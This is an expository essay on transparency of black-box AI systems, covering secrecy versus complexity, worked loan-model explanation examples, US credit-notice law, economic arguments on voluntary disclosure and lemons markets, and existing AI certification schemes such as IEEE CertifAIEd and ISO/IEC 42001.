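# Transparency of black-box AI systems: developer incentives, certificates and disclosure as a condition of release

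## What a black-box system is and what can be made transparent

A black-box system is a computer system whose users, and the people it affects, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. For example, a bank's software takes in a loan application and returns a risk score, but neither the loan officer nor the applicant can trace how it produced the score. Many such systems are built with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from a large set of examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Employers also use black-box systems to sort job applications, and American courts use them to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are black-box systems too.

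Transparency here means that true and usable information is available about how a system was built, how it works and how well it performs. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that transparency is the most cited principle in AI ethics, but that there is still little agreement about what it means or for whom. There is just as little agreement about whether it should come from developers acting voluntarily, certifiers who vouch for them, or legislators who bar a product from the market until its maker has documented or explained it.

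### Secrecy and complexity

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone, including the owner, to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls both kinds "black boxes". COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is opaque because its formula is proprietary. Journalists and criminologists have had to work backwards from its scores to argue about whether race plays any part in them beyond its correlation with age and criminal record. Publishing the formula would settle that question. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of small calculations whose settings, called parameters, come out of training. Publishing these parameters would reveal very little, because a rejected loan applicant could see every parameter of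 the lender's network and still not know why they were rejected.

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. An owner can end secrecy by disclosing the system, either voluntarily or because a court or regulator orders it. A complex model is still hard to understand after disclosure, so someone has to build a simpler model, approximate the complex one with a separate method, or test its behaviour from outside without trying to follow how it works. This is why a law requiring publication of source code does little to make a neural network understandable. Even a good explanation tool is of little use to outsiders if the owner keeps its results in-house.

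Complexity in this sense is a matter of degree. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) starts from a modest test, whether a person can run the model in their head and get the right output. It then names four mathematical properties that affect this. In a linear model, each extra $1,000 of debt changes a credit score by the same amount. In a monotonic model, more debt may hurt the score a little or a lot but never helps it. In a continuous model, a small change in debt never produces a sudden jump in the score. Dimensionality is the number of variables, and people lose track of how variables combine once there are more than a few.

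A model can fail all four tests without using machine learning. Selbst and Barocas cite a credit-scoring system that was in use in 1980, when the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described it. Applicants who had lived at their present address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had been there between six months and 1 year 5 months got 30, so someone could gain nine points by moving house after a year. Applicants who had stayed between 1 year 6 months and 3 years 5 months got 27, and the score did not return to 39 until they had stayed seven and a half years.

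A rule can be public and simple and still make no sense to anyone. In an example that Selbst and Barocas take from the law professor Paul Ohm, the fruit that people eat for breakfast predicts which shoes an advertiser should show them. To judge a rule like that, an outsider needs to know why the developers chose this target, what they tried and rejected, and what constraints they worked under. This information isn't visible in even a simple model, so it has to come from documents.

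In practice, secrecy and complexity are harder to separate, because somebody chose the complicated model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make this point in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* and conclude that nobody should take a plea of complexity at face value. They mainly criticize deliberate opacity, which owners defend by saying that competitors would copy the system and that applicants would "game" it. In lending, gaming means improving a score without becoming any more likely to repay. Either worry can be genuine, but an owner can also use it to hide a badly built system, and outsiders who cannot see the system cannot tell the difference.

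### What there is to disclose, and to whom

A developer holds several kinds of information about a black-box system and can release some without the rest, although people often argue about whether to "open" the box as if the choice were all or nothing.

| Information | What it would be for a lender's model | Who can make most use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the past loan records came from, and which years and groups they cover | Auditors, regulators, business customers |
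| Design | The outcome the model predicts, its inputs, its type, its intended uses | Regulators, business customers, the public |
| Test results | How often the model wrongly refuses and wrongly accepts, overall and by group | The public, regulators, business customers |
| Reasons for a single decision | "Missed payment in the past year" | The applicant |
| Internal workings | Code and parameters | Auditors, regulators, courts |

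Cofone and Strandburg treat publication to everyone as the standard to aim for. Since that would include applicants who might game the score and competitors who might copy it, they consider each item of information separately. They place the error profile and the spread of decisions across groups among the safest items to disclose, because neither helps anybody cheat or copy. The error profile gives the rates of wrong refusals and wrong acceptances for the whole population and for each sizeable group. If the figures show that a lender wrongly refuses good payers in one group far more often than in another, the lender has to justify the gap and, if it cannot, disclose more.

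A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so part of any error profile has to be estimated. Cofone and Strandburg answer that decisions by group are observable regardless, and that a lender with no error estimate at all has already failed a minimum standard. Their answer addresses disparities between groups, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the model is accurate.

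Code and parameters suit a smaller audience that can read them, such as an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, an expert agency, or a court that restricts access with a protective order. These intermediaries have their own interests (auditors, for example, have paying clients), and Cofone and Strandburg concede that there is no perfect solution to this. Business customers may need disclosure too. A bank that licenses a score from a vendor may know as little about its error rates as the applicants do, so Cofone and Strandburg propose that designers calculate error profiles and give them to the firms that deploy the system.

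These audiences also want different things. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observes that builders ask whether the system works as intended, while people affected by its decisions ask whether they were treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. Current practice seems to suit the builders better. Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026, and 53% of the 94 builders thought that transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the 56 policymakers and 28% of the 250 end-users. The sample came from an online panel and the researchers' own contacts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is unsurprising because builders write most of the documents.

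### One loan, explained two ways

A lender might use a model with two inputs, high debt and a recent missed payment, whose output is the estimated chance that the applicant will default.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt not high | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| High debt | 0.20 | 0.60 |

This is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. The table is the model, so readers don't need a separate explanation. Anyone who has the table can find their own cell, see what would move them to a better one, and notice that having both warning signs is much worse than either suggests alone.

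Now suppose a black box produces the same four numbers. An outsider could recover the table with four queries. But thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, so people turn to post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a black-box system's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One popular family of methods uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In the loan case, the members are the two inputs, and the amount to divide is the rise in risk from 0.10, for an applicant with neither warning sign, to 0.60, for an applicant with both. The method introduces the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with its average effect.

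Two inputs give two orders. If debt comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, and the missed payment then raises it from 0.20 to 0.60. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, and debt then raises it from 0.30 to 0.60. Averaging gives:

- High debt: (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20
- Missed payment: (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30

The two shares sum to 0.50, exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.60. Much of the method's appeal is that it accounts for the whole rise without counting any part of it twice.

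The Shapley attribution does not show the interaction between the two signs. On their own they add 0.10 and 0.20, which would put an applicant with both at 0.40. The model puts that applicant at 0.60, so 0.20 of the risk comes from the combination, and the Shapley calculation gives half of that to each input. A different model might put the risk at 0.10 with neither sign, 0.30 with high debt alone, 0.40 with a missed payment alone and 0.60 with both. That model has no interaction, since high debt always adds 0.20 and a missed payment always adds 0.30, but its Shapley attribution for the same applicant is also 0.20 and 0.30.

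The difference between the models can decide whether the applicant gets a loan. Suppose both lenders give the same explanation and refuse anyone whose risk is above 0.35. If the applicant then pays down the debt, the risk falls to 0.30 under the original model, and that lender approves the loan. Under the model without interaction, the risk falls only to 0.40, and the other lender refuses again.

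The attribution splits the rise correctly, but the applicant wanted to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation comes closer to answering that: "without the missed payment your estimated risk would have been 0.20, and we would have approved the loan." *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups such statements with the "principal reasons" that American lenders already give, because both pick out a few features that mattered to one decision without showing the rest of the model. Other methods report interactions separately, but thirty inputs make 435 pairs, and a list that long explains little. All of this assumes that the post-hoc method has captured the black box correctly, which Rudin and others dispute.

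### Large language models

Large language models are opaque in ways that the loan example does not capture. Their input is free text, so there is no ready-made factor called "debt" to credit with 0.20. They also have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats their opacity as intrinsic, meaning that it would remain even if developers kept no secrets. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which concerns how a finished neural network arrives at an output, from learning opacity, which concerns how training produced that network. Developers of language models face both. One partial remedy is the model card, or system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its intended uses, known limits and test results. Many current models also write out their reasoning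 before they answer, and a user or auditor can read that text where the developer shows it, though nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. Researchers who work on internal mechanisms study the computation itself. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each published work identifying patterns inside a language model that correspond to recognisable concepts. Cofone and Strandburg cite both as evidence that specialists can study even technically opaque models rigorously, though identifying such patterns falls short of explaining why a model gave a particular answer to a particular person.

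### From credit notices to the present dispute

Legal duties to explain a score go back to American credit law. In 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which let consumers see the files that credit bureaus kept on them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending, and under it a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the reasoning behind the 1976 amendments, which was that applicants benefit from learning that the problem is a short residence or a recent change of job, rather than only that they missed the lender's standards. That year the Federal Reserve Board also proposed to extend the statement of reasons from denials and terminations of credit to every adverse action, with a sample form whose use would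 count as compliance (New York Fed, 1976).

Most lenders still take their reasons from such a form. The version Selbst and Barocas reproduce lists some two dozen, from "no credit file" to "length of employment". Regulation B, which implements the act, does not accept "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason, and its official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Taylor had already pointed out that in a points system with eight factors, an applicant who falls one point short could truthfully be given all eight as the principal reason. A notice also covers only one person's result, so it cannot show whether a lender refuses one group more often than another.

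A duty to explain may change which models firms build as well as what they tell people. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that lenders appeared to avoid very complex models and to keep to inputs with an intuitive link to default. They thought the credit laws were the likely cause, but they inferred this rather than measuring it.

The law professor Frank Pasquale extended the concern beyond lending in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about hidden algorithms in search, finance and reputation scoring. The title uses "black box" to mean both a recording device, like the one in an aircraft, and a mechanism whose inner workings nobody can see. Much of Pasquale's complaint was that firms recorded more and more about individuals while trade-secret law let them hide what they did with the records.

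As machine learning spread, the debate focused more on complexity. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a machine-learning tool for screening CVs because it disadvantaged women. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect the same year, with a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. American policy has been less steady. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular stating that lenders using complex algorithms, including AI, still had to meet the notice requirement (Krieg DeVault, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*). The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but this did not by itself end the duty to give reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal a statute. States have been adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require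 banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

These credit rules apply to decisions made with a system already in use. The present dispute starts earlier, when a developer first offers the system, and concerns three instruments. Under voluntary disclosure, the developer decides what to publish, when, and for whom. A certificate is a statement by a body other than the developer that a system or organisation meets published criteria. The vendor of the loan model above, for example, might pay an assessor to check its error rates and show the result to banks. A release condition is a legal duty to do something before or when the product is first offered, such as preparing technical documentation or telling customers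 about the system's limits. Legislators can combine these instruments, as European Union law does where it requires an outside body to check a product before sale. The instruments differ most in what happens to a developer that discloses nothing. Under a voluntary regime, customers draw their own conclusions from its silence. Where certificates exist, the developer goes without a mark that some buyers may insist on, and under a release condition it cannot lawfully sell the system.

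## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

Developers have a commercial reason to be open if buyers will pay more for a system they can assess. A vendor whose credit model has low error rates gains by publishing them, and banks will wonder why another vendor publishes nothing. When disclosure is left to developers, no regulator has to decide which facts matter, and what vendors disclose can change as quickly as their products do. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, almost all sellers will disclose, not only the best ones.

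### How silence unravels

Suppose five vendors each sell one credit model, and the models are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to any bank that uses them. Each vendor knows the value of its own model. Banks know only the five possible values, but they can check any claim a vendor makes. They bid against each other until a model sells for what they believe it is worth. If no vendor discloses anything, every model sells for the average, 60.

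The vendors of the two best models can get more than 60 by proving what their models are worth. Once they do, banks know that a silent vendor's model is worth 20, 40 or 60, so they will pay only 40 for it. That gives the vendor of the model worth 60 a reason to disclose too, and so on down.

| Models whose vendors are silent | Price of a silent vendor's model | Vendors who now disclose |
|---|---|---|
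| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | None |

Economists call this unravelling. By the end, banks know the value of all five models, including the one whose vendor disclosed nothing.

Buyers who can follow the reasoning don't need to go through the rounds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully states that there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. A seller who gives no number should expect buyers to pay only what an empty box is worth. In general, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has told them.

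To prove this, suppose that two sellers whose products differ in quality made the same statement. Buyers could not tell the products apart, so the price would fall between their two values. The seller of the better product would then earn more by stating its exact quality, so the shared statement was not that seller's best choice.

The proof does not require the seller to have competitors. Grossman called the result "reasonably obvious" for a market that new sellers can freely enter, and focused more on a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again. New products often come from a single firm, and buyers know least about new products. So the argument could apply to a developer whose system has no close competitor.

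Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport any, and his commission rises with the quantity the buyer chooses to purchase. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to report everything.

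### When disclosure costs something

Now suppose that proving a model's value costs the vendor 15, perhaps for an outside test. The vendors of the two best models still gain by disclosing, since they keep 85 (100 − 15) and 65 (80 − 15) instead of the 60 they would get if every vendor stayed silent. The price of an undisclosed model then falls to 40, so the vendor whose model is worth 60 also discloses and keeps 45. The remaining models, worth 20 and 40, sell for 30 each. The vendor of the better one would keep only 25 by disclosing, so both vendors stay silent and unravelling stops.

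The outcome depends partly on how suspicious banks are to begin with. If they assume that any silent vendor's model is worth 20, the vendor with the model worth 40 will pay for the test, because the 25 it has left afterwards is more than the 20 it would get by staying silent.

In the example, the five models sell for 300 in total whether or not vendors disclose, so the three tests cost 45 and only move money between vendors. Requiring the two silent vendors to test their models would cost another 30, and banks would learn only which model is worth 20 and which is worth 40. A mandate could be worth its cost if banks then stopped using the worst model, or if vendors built better models in order to have something good to report. The example leaves out both possibilities, so it doesn't show that the two vendors' silence is a failure that a mandate should fix. Milgrom (2009), in *What the Seller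 Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers who find testing and reporting costly will do too little or too much of it, and the example is consistent with either answer.

### What buyers have to check, know and suspect

The argument depends on claims that someone can verify. Grossman's example is the weight of a diamond, which a third party can check cheaply after the sale. He contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A claim about a model's error rate on a named set of past loans is fairly close to the diamond example, while "our model is fair" is closer to the doctor's claim. The argument also assumes that sellers don't lie, so even its purest form relies on a law against fraud or on enforceable guarantees.

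Where a claim is too costly to explain or check, Grossman proposes a warranty that pays out on an outcome both sides can observe. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a bank when it works and 30 when it fails. A full warranty pays the bank 70 after a failure, so the bank ends up with 100 minus the price in either case and doesn't need to know the failure rate. The bank would pay the most for full cover, so if a vendor offers less, the bank can infer that the vendor probably expects to gain at its expense.

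Warranties are promising for black-box systems because nobody has to understand the model to see that it has failed. However, a bank can see which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. A vendor could therefore insure the bank against wrongly accepting applicants much more easily than against wrongly refusing them, which is the error applicants most need protection from.

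Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. In the apple example, they know that the seller has counted. A developer may never have measured its model's error rates by group, and a bank that sees no figures cannot easily tell whether the vendor is hiding a bad result or has no result. If banks give silent vendors the benefit of the doubt, vendors have a reason not to run the test. Banks could avoid this by treating a missing test as a failed one, but they would have to know which tests to ask for.

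Finally, buyers have to be sceptical when developers withhold information, and laboratory evidence suggests that many people aren't sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game in which senders chose how much of their private information to disclose to receivers, who then acted on what they were told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

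Credulity of this kind is enough to stop the unravelling even when disclosure is free. If banks in the example paid 45 for any silent vendor's model, the vendors with models worth 20 and 40 would both keep quiet. Those two models are worth 30 on average, so banks would overpay by an average of 15. A large lender that buys many models and tracks how they perform might learn to pay less. I expect a small bank that buys one model every few years would learn much less, although the experiment did not test professional buyers of either sort.

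### Two firms that compete on explanation

Unravelling applies to facts about quality. An explanation of a single decision can also be something that customers value in itself, as part of the product. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model it this way. Two firms sell an AI-based product, such as a loan, and compete on price, quality and explanation. Customers can already see the price and the quality. A customer's utility from buying is:

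V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is the value to the customer of having either firm's product, q is the firm's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, from 0 to 1, and p is the price. The last term is the loss from an explanation that doesn't suit the customer. Customers are spread along a line from 0 to 1, with each customer at x and the firm's method of explanation at e, so |x − e| measures how badly the method fits. For instance, a firm's explanations may concentrate on credit history when a customer's result depended on employment. How much customers mind a poor fit is t, and ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full.

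If t is 1 and the firms are at 0 and 1, a customer at 0.2 loses 0.1 with the nearer firm and 0.4 with the other when both explain half of each decision. At equal quality, the nearer firm could charge up to 0.3 more and still keep this customer. If both firms explain everything, the customer loses nothing with either, and the nearer firm no longer has this advantage. Explanation therefore helps customers directly, but it also makes the firms easier to substitute for each other, which pushes prices down.

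The firms' methods are fixed before the game starts, either at the same point on the line or at opposite ends. The game then has three stages:

1. Each firm decides whether to offer explanations.
2. Each firm chooses its quality, at a cost of βq².
3. Each firm chooses its price.

Mohammadi and colleagues solve their model backwards, starting with the prices that would follow from each pair of qualities. A policymaker sets the explanation level ξ to maximise total welfare (profits plus customers' utility). Both firms must explain at that level if explanation is mandatory, while each can explain at that level or not at all if it is optional.

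A mandate is redundant when βt is small. Customers then sort themselves by how much they care about quality, and the better firm charges twice as much as the other. Both firms explain voluntarily, because a firm that alone stopped explaining would offer its customers less while its rival's offer stayed the same. This is the most favourable result for leaving disclosure to developers. However, a small t means, as Mohammadi and colleagues put it, that "the market does not care so much about explanations", so a mandate is unnecessary mainly where few people would miss them.

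Where customers care more, Mohammadi and colleagues find that at most the higher-quality firm offers explanations under an optional standard, so the other firm's customers receive no explanation. Under a mandate, both firms' customers receive one. Overall, they find that mandates generally raise total welfare compared with optional explanation, which is easy to overlook given the paper's title.

The title refers to a mandate for full explanation. With opposite methods and both t and β equal to 1, each firm in the relevant market charges 1 − ξ, where ξ is the share of each decision that the firms explain. If both explain half, each sells to half the customers at 0.5 and takes in 0.25, far more than the 0.007 it spends on quality. If both explain everything, the price falls to zero, neither can recover the 0.007, and both leave the market, so customers lose the product. The best mandate sets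 the level slightly below full explanation, at 1 − 1/(72βt), or 98.6% in the example. If the firms use the same method, Mohammadi and colleagues find no stable outcome above an explanation level of 4/(9βt), or 44% in the example.

The predicted collapse doesn't seem to follow from the model as stated. At full explanation, the last term of the utility function is zero for every customer, so t can no longer affect anyone's choice. Yet the predicted collapse occurs only when βt is greater than 4/9. The firms could still compete on quality, with one selling a better product at a higher price, and the paper's formulas for that kind of market give both firms a profit whatever t is.

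In the journal version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2025) model a policymaker who maximises consumer surplus instead of total welfare. They still conclude that requiring full explanation can hurt both firms and consumers. In *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, a university account of the work, Davis gives the more plausible reason that firms offering less than full explanation may have more incentive to improve their products. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues favour flexible rules over full transparency, but also over no regulation.

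The most important question for the voluntary case is what firms would do without any rule. In the 2022 paper, unregulated firms with opposite methods both settle at an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36βt), or 97.2% in the example, which would leave a regulator little to add. But the profit formulas in the paper's appendix suggest otherwise. If one firm stays at 97.2% and the other drops explanations entirely, the second firm's profit rises from 0.007 to 0.111, because the two no longer compete so hard on price. If neither explains, each earns about 0.49, and neither can gain by being the only one to start. In a market like this, firms would have good reason not to explain, even though explanation is free and customers want it.

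Mohammadi and colleagues also solve a simpler model in which each firm has only two possible prices and two possible qualities. They suggest this model suits markets such as lending, where interest rates may be similar everywhere. With opposite methods, the unregulated market does better than the regulated one for some parameter values, worse for others, and equally well for the rest.

### How much depends on the assumptions

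In the model, explanation is free because good explanation software is open source. But firms would still have to check that the software's output is right and deal with customers who dispute it. The model also assumes that explanation doesn't reduce accuracy, based on Rudin's argument that simple models often match complex ones on structured data. This is reasonable for credit records, but Mohammadi and colleagues mention medical images and self-driving cars as harder cases. They leave out copying by competitors because they knew of no case in which explanations had led to it. If any of these problems is large, mandates look worse than in the model, and firms also have less reason to explain voluntarily.

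By contrast, the assumption that every customer buys from one of the two firms may understate the case for voluntary disclosure, because it rules out explanations bringing in customers who would otherwise have stayed away out of distrust. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, write that customers increasingly expect firms to explain algorithmic decisions. If some of them refuse to buy without an explanation, a firm can gain sales by providing one. The assumption also fits lending poorly, because the person who most wants an explanation is usually an applicant whom the lender has just refused and who has therefore bought nothing.

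### When the person scored is not the buyer

The whole argument from competition has the same difficulty. A bank chooses its credit model, and applicants have no say. Applicants can at least try another bank, but a defendant assessed with COMPAS cannot try another court. Competition gives vendors a reason to tell banks and courts what they want to know, which may not include anything applicants or defendants want to know.

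A lender's interests partly overlap with those of its applicants. It loses money whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has its own reason to ask a vendor how often its system makes that error. But a lender with plenty of applicants may not care much about a high error rate in one small group.

A better reply is that the law can give lenders a reason to care about applicants' interests when they buy a model, without regulating the model's release. American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, so they need models that can supply reasons, and vendors compete to provide them. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax moved towards more explainable models because of these duties, though the source they cite is Equifax's own website. Developers, who know their systems best, still choose the method. But this competition depends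 on a legal duty, and buyers will ask vendors only for what that duty covers. A duty to give reasons does not make a lender ask for error rates by group or publish them.

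## The case for voluntary certificates

A bank may know what it wants to learn about a credit model but be unable to check the vendor's claims. With a certificate, a third party checks them, and the bank has to trust only that party. Vendors don't have to apply, but supporters expect the better ones to do so because, without proof of quality, they may not be able to charge enough to cover their costs.

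### How a certificate can bring good products back

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how uncertainty about quality can drive good products off the market. His main example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", or bad car, and the buyer does not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, described the article as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

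Suppose that half the credit models on offer are worth 100 to a bank and cost 80 to make, while the other half are worth 40 and cost 30. A bank that cannot tell them apart will pay at most 70, their average value. Vendors of good models would lose 10 on each sale at that price, so they leave. Banks then realise that only bad models remain and pay 40, which still gives those vendors a profit of 10. Economists call this adverse selection. It prevents a sale that would have given a bank and a good vendor a combined gain of 20, even though nobody has lied.

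Now suppose that a reliable assessor certifies good models for 5 each. A certified model sells for 100, so its vendor keeps 15 after paying for production and the certificate. If there are 50 vendors of each kind and each makes one sale, certificates raise the total gain from trade from 500 to 1,250. Certificates here lead to sales that would not otherwise happen, whereas testing in the unravelling example only moved money between vendors.

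A certificate would also raise the price of a bad model from 40 to 100, so the scheme works only if vendors of bad models cannot get one for less than the 60 they would gain. Vendors of good models will pay no more than 20 for a certificate. If proving a model's quality costs more than that, good models stay off the market even if the assessor is honest.

Certificates can keep good vendors in the market even if the assessor is fairly careless. Suppose one in ten bad models passes. Applying costs a bad vendor 5 and brings an expected gain of slightly more than 5, so every bad vendor has a reason to apply. If they all do, one certified model in eleven is bad, and banks will pay only about 94.5 for a certified model. Some of them will get a model worth 40 at that price, but good vendors still make a profit of 9.5. Good vendors would leave again only if more than a third of bad models passed,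 because the price would then fall below 85, the cost of making and certifying a good model.

Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and professional licences as institutions that counteract the problem. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that certificates are especially useful for two kinds of quality. The first kind, "credence attributes", can be detected by outsiders only at great cost or after many observations. Bias is an example, because a single rejected applicant cannot tell whether the lender rejects too many people from the same group. The second kind, "Potemkin attributes", cannot be detected without inside information. For example, a bank cannot tell from using a credit model how thoroughly the vendor tested it.

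### From criteria to certificate

A vendor that wants a certificate for its credit model would typically go through these steps:

1. **Criteria.** The owner of the scheme publishes what applicants must show, for instance that they have measured wrongful refusals by group and give customers the results.
2. **Evidence.** The vendor hands over documents and test results, and sometimes gives access to the model itself.
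3. **Assessment.** An assessor reviews the evidence, interviews staff and may run separate tests.
4. **Accreditation.** Before the assessor takes on clients, another body checks that it is competent and impartial.
5. **Decision.** The certifier, which may or may not be the same organisation as the assessor, grants or refuses the certificate.
6. **Surveillance.** The assessor returns at intervals to check that the vendor still meets the criteria.
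7. **Recertification.** The vendor applies again when the certificate expires or the model changes substantially.

Cihon and colleagues use research on certification in other industries to explain what makes certificates accurate. Assessors should be independent, collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and reassess continuously. The process should not be so burdensome that good applicants stay away, and failing should be costly. In the lemons example, a bad vendor that fails loses only the fee, since its model would have sold for 40 anyway. Fewer bad vendors would apply if the assessor published failures and banks then avoided those vendors' other products.

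Even an accurate certificate can fail to achieve its purpose, a problem Cihon and colleagues call "means-ends decoupling". For example, a vendor could meet every documentation criterion with documents that loan applicants cannot understand.

Much of the system needed for these steps already exists. Kuch and Kirmes explain how it applies to AI in *AI Certification: An Accreditation Perspective*. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they know the system well but also have a stake in it. Under the international standards they describe, the ISO/IEC 17000 series, only an independent accredited body can issue a certificate, and a vendor's assurance about its own model counts as a declaration. Accreditation also allows other countries to recognise an assessor's results, which saves vendors from repeating expensive assessments.

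Assessors can inspect a dataset, test a model, check a vendor's claims about explainability, or audit the whole organisation. Kuch and Kirmes think these methods can establish the properties of simple systems with some certainty. Deep neural networks are the hardest systems for outsiders to understand, and Kuch and Kirmes say assessors have to evaluate them indirectly, by examining how the developer manages the system and monitors it in use. This is partly because experts have not agreed on basic measures, such as how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or when a model counts as robust.

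### What existing schemes certify

Four schemes show how much the meaning of a certificate can vary. IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs CertifAIEd. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and inspection company, offers TRUSTED AI. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) has developed a scheme with the certification company CertX. Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe it in *AI Assessment in Practice*. The fourth, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

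| Scheme | What it certifies | Where transparency comes in | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product, service or system | Its own set of criteria, with six supporting factors and three obstacles | Open to applicants in 2026, with a product registry |
| TRUSTED AI | A machine-learning application for a defined use | Explainability and interpretability, among many other requirements | On offer, for supervised learning only |
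| ZHAW and CertX | An AI system | 29 objectives, with 53 ways of meeting them | Tried on two use cases |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Procedures, with no verdict on any one model | Published in December 2023 |

IEEE has the most detailed public criteria for transparency itself. An applicant must publish a summary of the system's design, tell users that they are dealing with AI, let them opt out and challenge decisions, and log the outcome of every input. The evidence includes organisation charts, design specifications, user manuals, accuracy figures and audit reports. Assessors score the evidence from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 ("meets baseline requirements") is usually enough to pass. Riskier systems must meet more of the criteria, and critical elements may need a higher score.

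The three obstacles are concealed side effects, fear of liability and the protection of trade secrets. IEEE forbids applicants to cite trade secrets as a reason to minimise transparency, which is a strict rule for a voluntary scheme. However, the evidence for compliance is a document in which the applicant explains its own choices and compromises, so much depends on how rigorously the assessor questions that explanation. The published transparency criteria also don't require error rates by group, which Cofone and Strandburg consider among the safest items to disclose. IEEE covers algorithmic bias under separate criteria.

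TÜV AUSTRIA certifies that an application is robust, safe and suitable for its stated purpose. Its assessors check documents, interview staff and inspect the technical components, using 56 categories. The scheme applies to supervised learning, in which a model is trained on examples that come with the right answer, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". It could therefore cover most credit models, but not large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the white paper behind the scheme, denies that deep-learning models are black boxes. It says that distrust is justified mainly where developers lack competence, which may be why the certificate concentrates on sound development.

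The Swiss scheme goes furthest in linking transparency criteria to particular technical methods. Applicants identify who needs an explanation, decide what kind each audience needs, then choose methods and justify the choice. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, Denzel, Brunner and colleagues demonstrated this on a neural network that classifies images of skin lesions. They named physicians and developers as the audiences and left out patients. For the physicians they chose SHAP, a method based on Shapley values that marks the parts of an image that counted for or against a diagnosis of cancer.

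In the same exercise, reliability tests measured a mean accuracy of 71.3% with moderate camera noise and 67.5% with stronger noise and larger changes in brightness. The transparency test produced a picture rather than a number, and Denzel and colleagues judged that it seemed to agree overall with the signs of malignancy that physicians look for. They call the shortage of suitable metrics concerning. An assessor can confirm that the applicant chose and documented an explanation method, but has little basis for judging whether the explanation is good enough. Two lenders whose different models give the same Shapley attribution, as in the loan example, could both pass.

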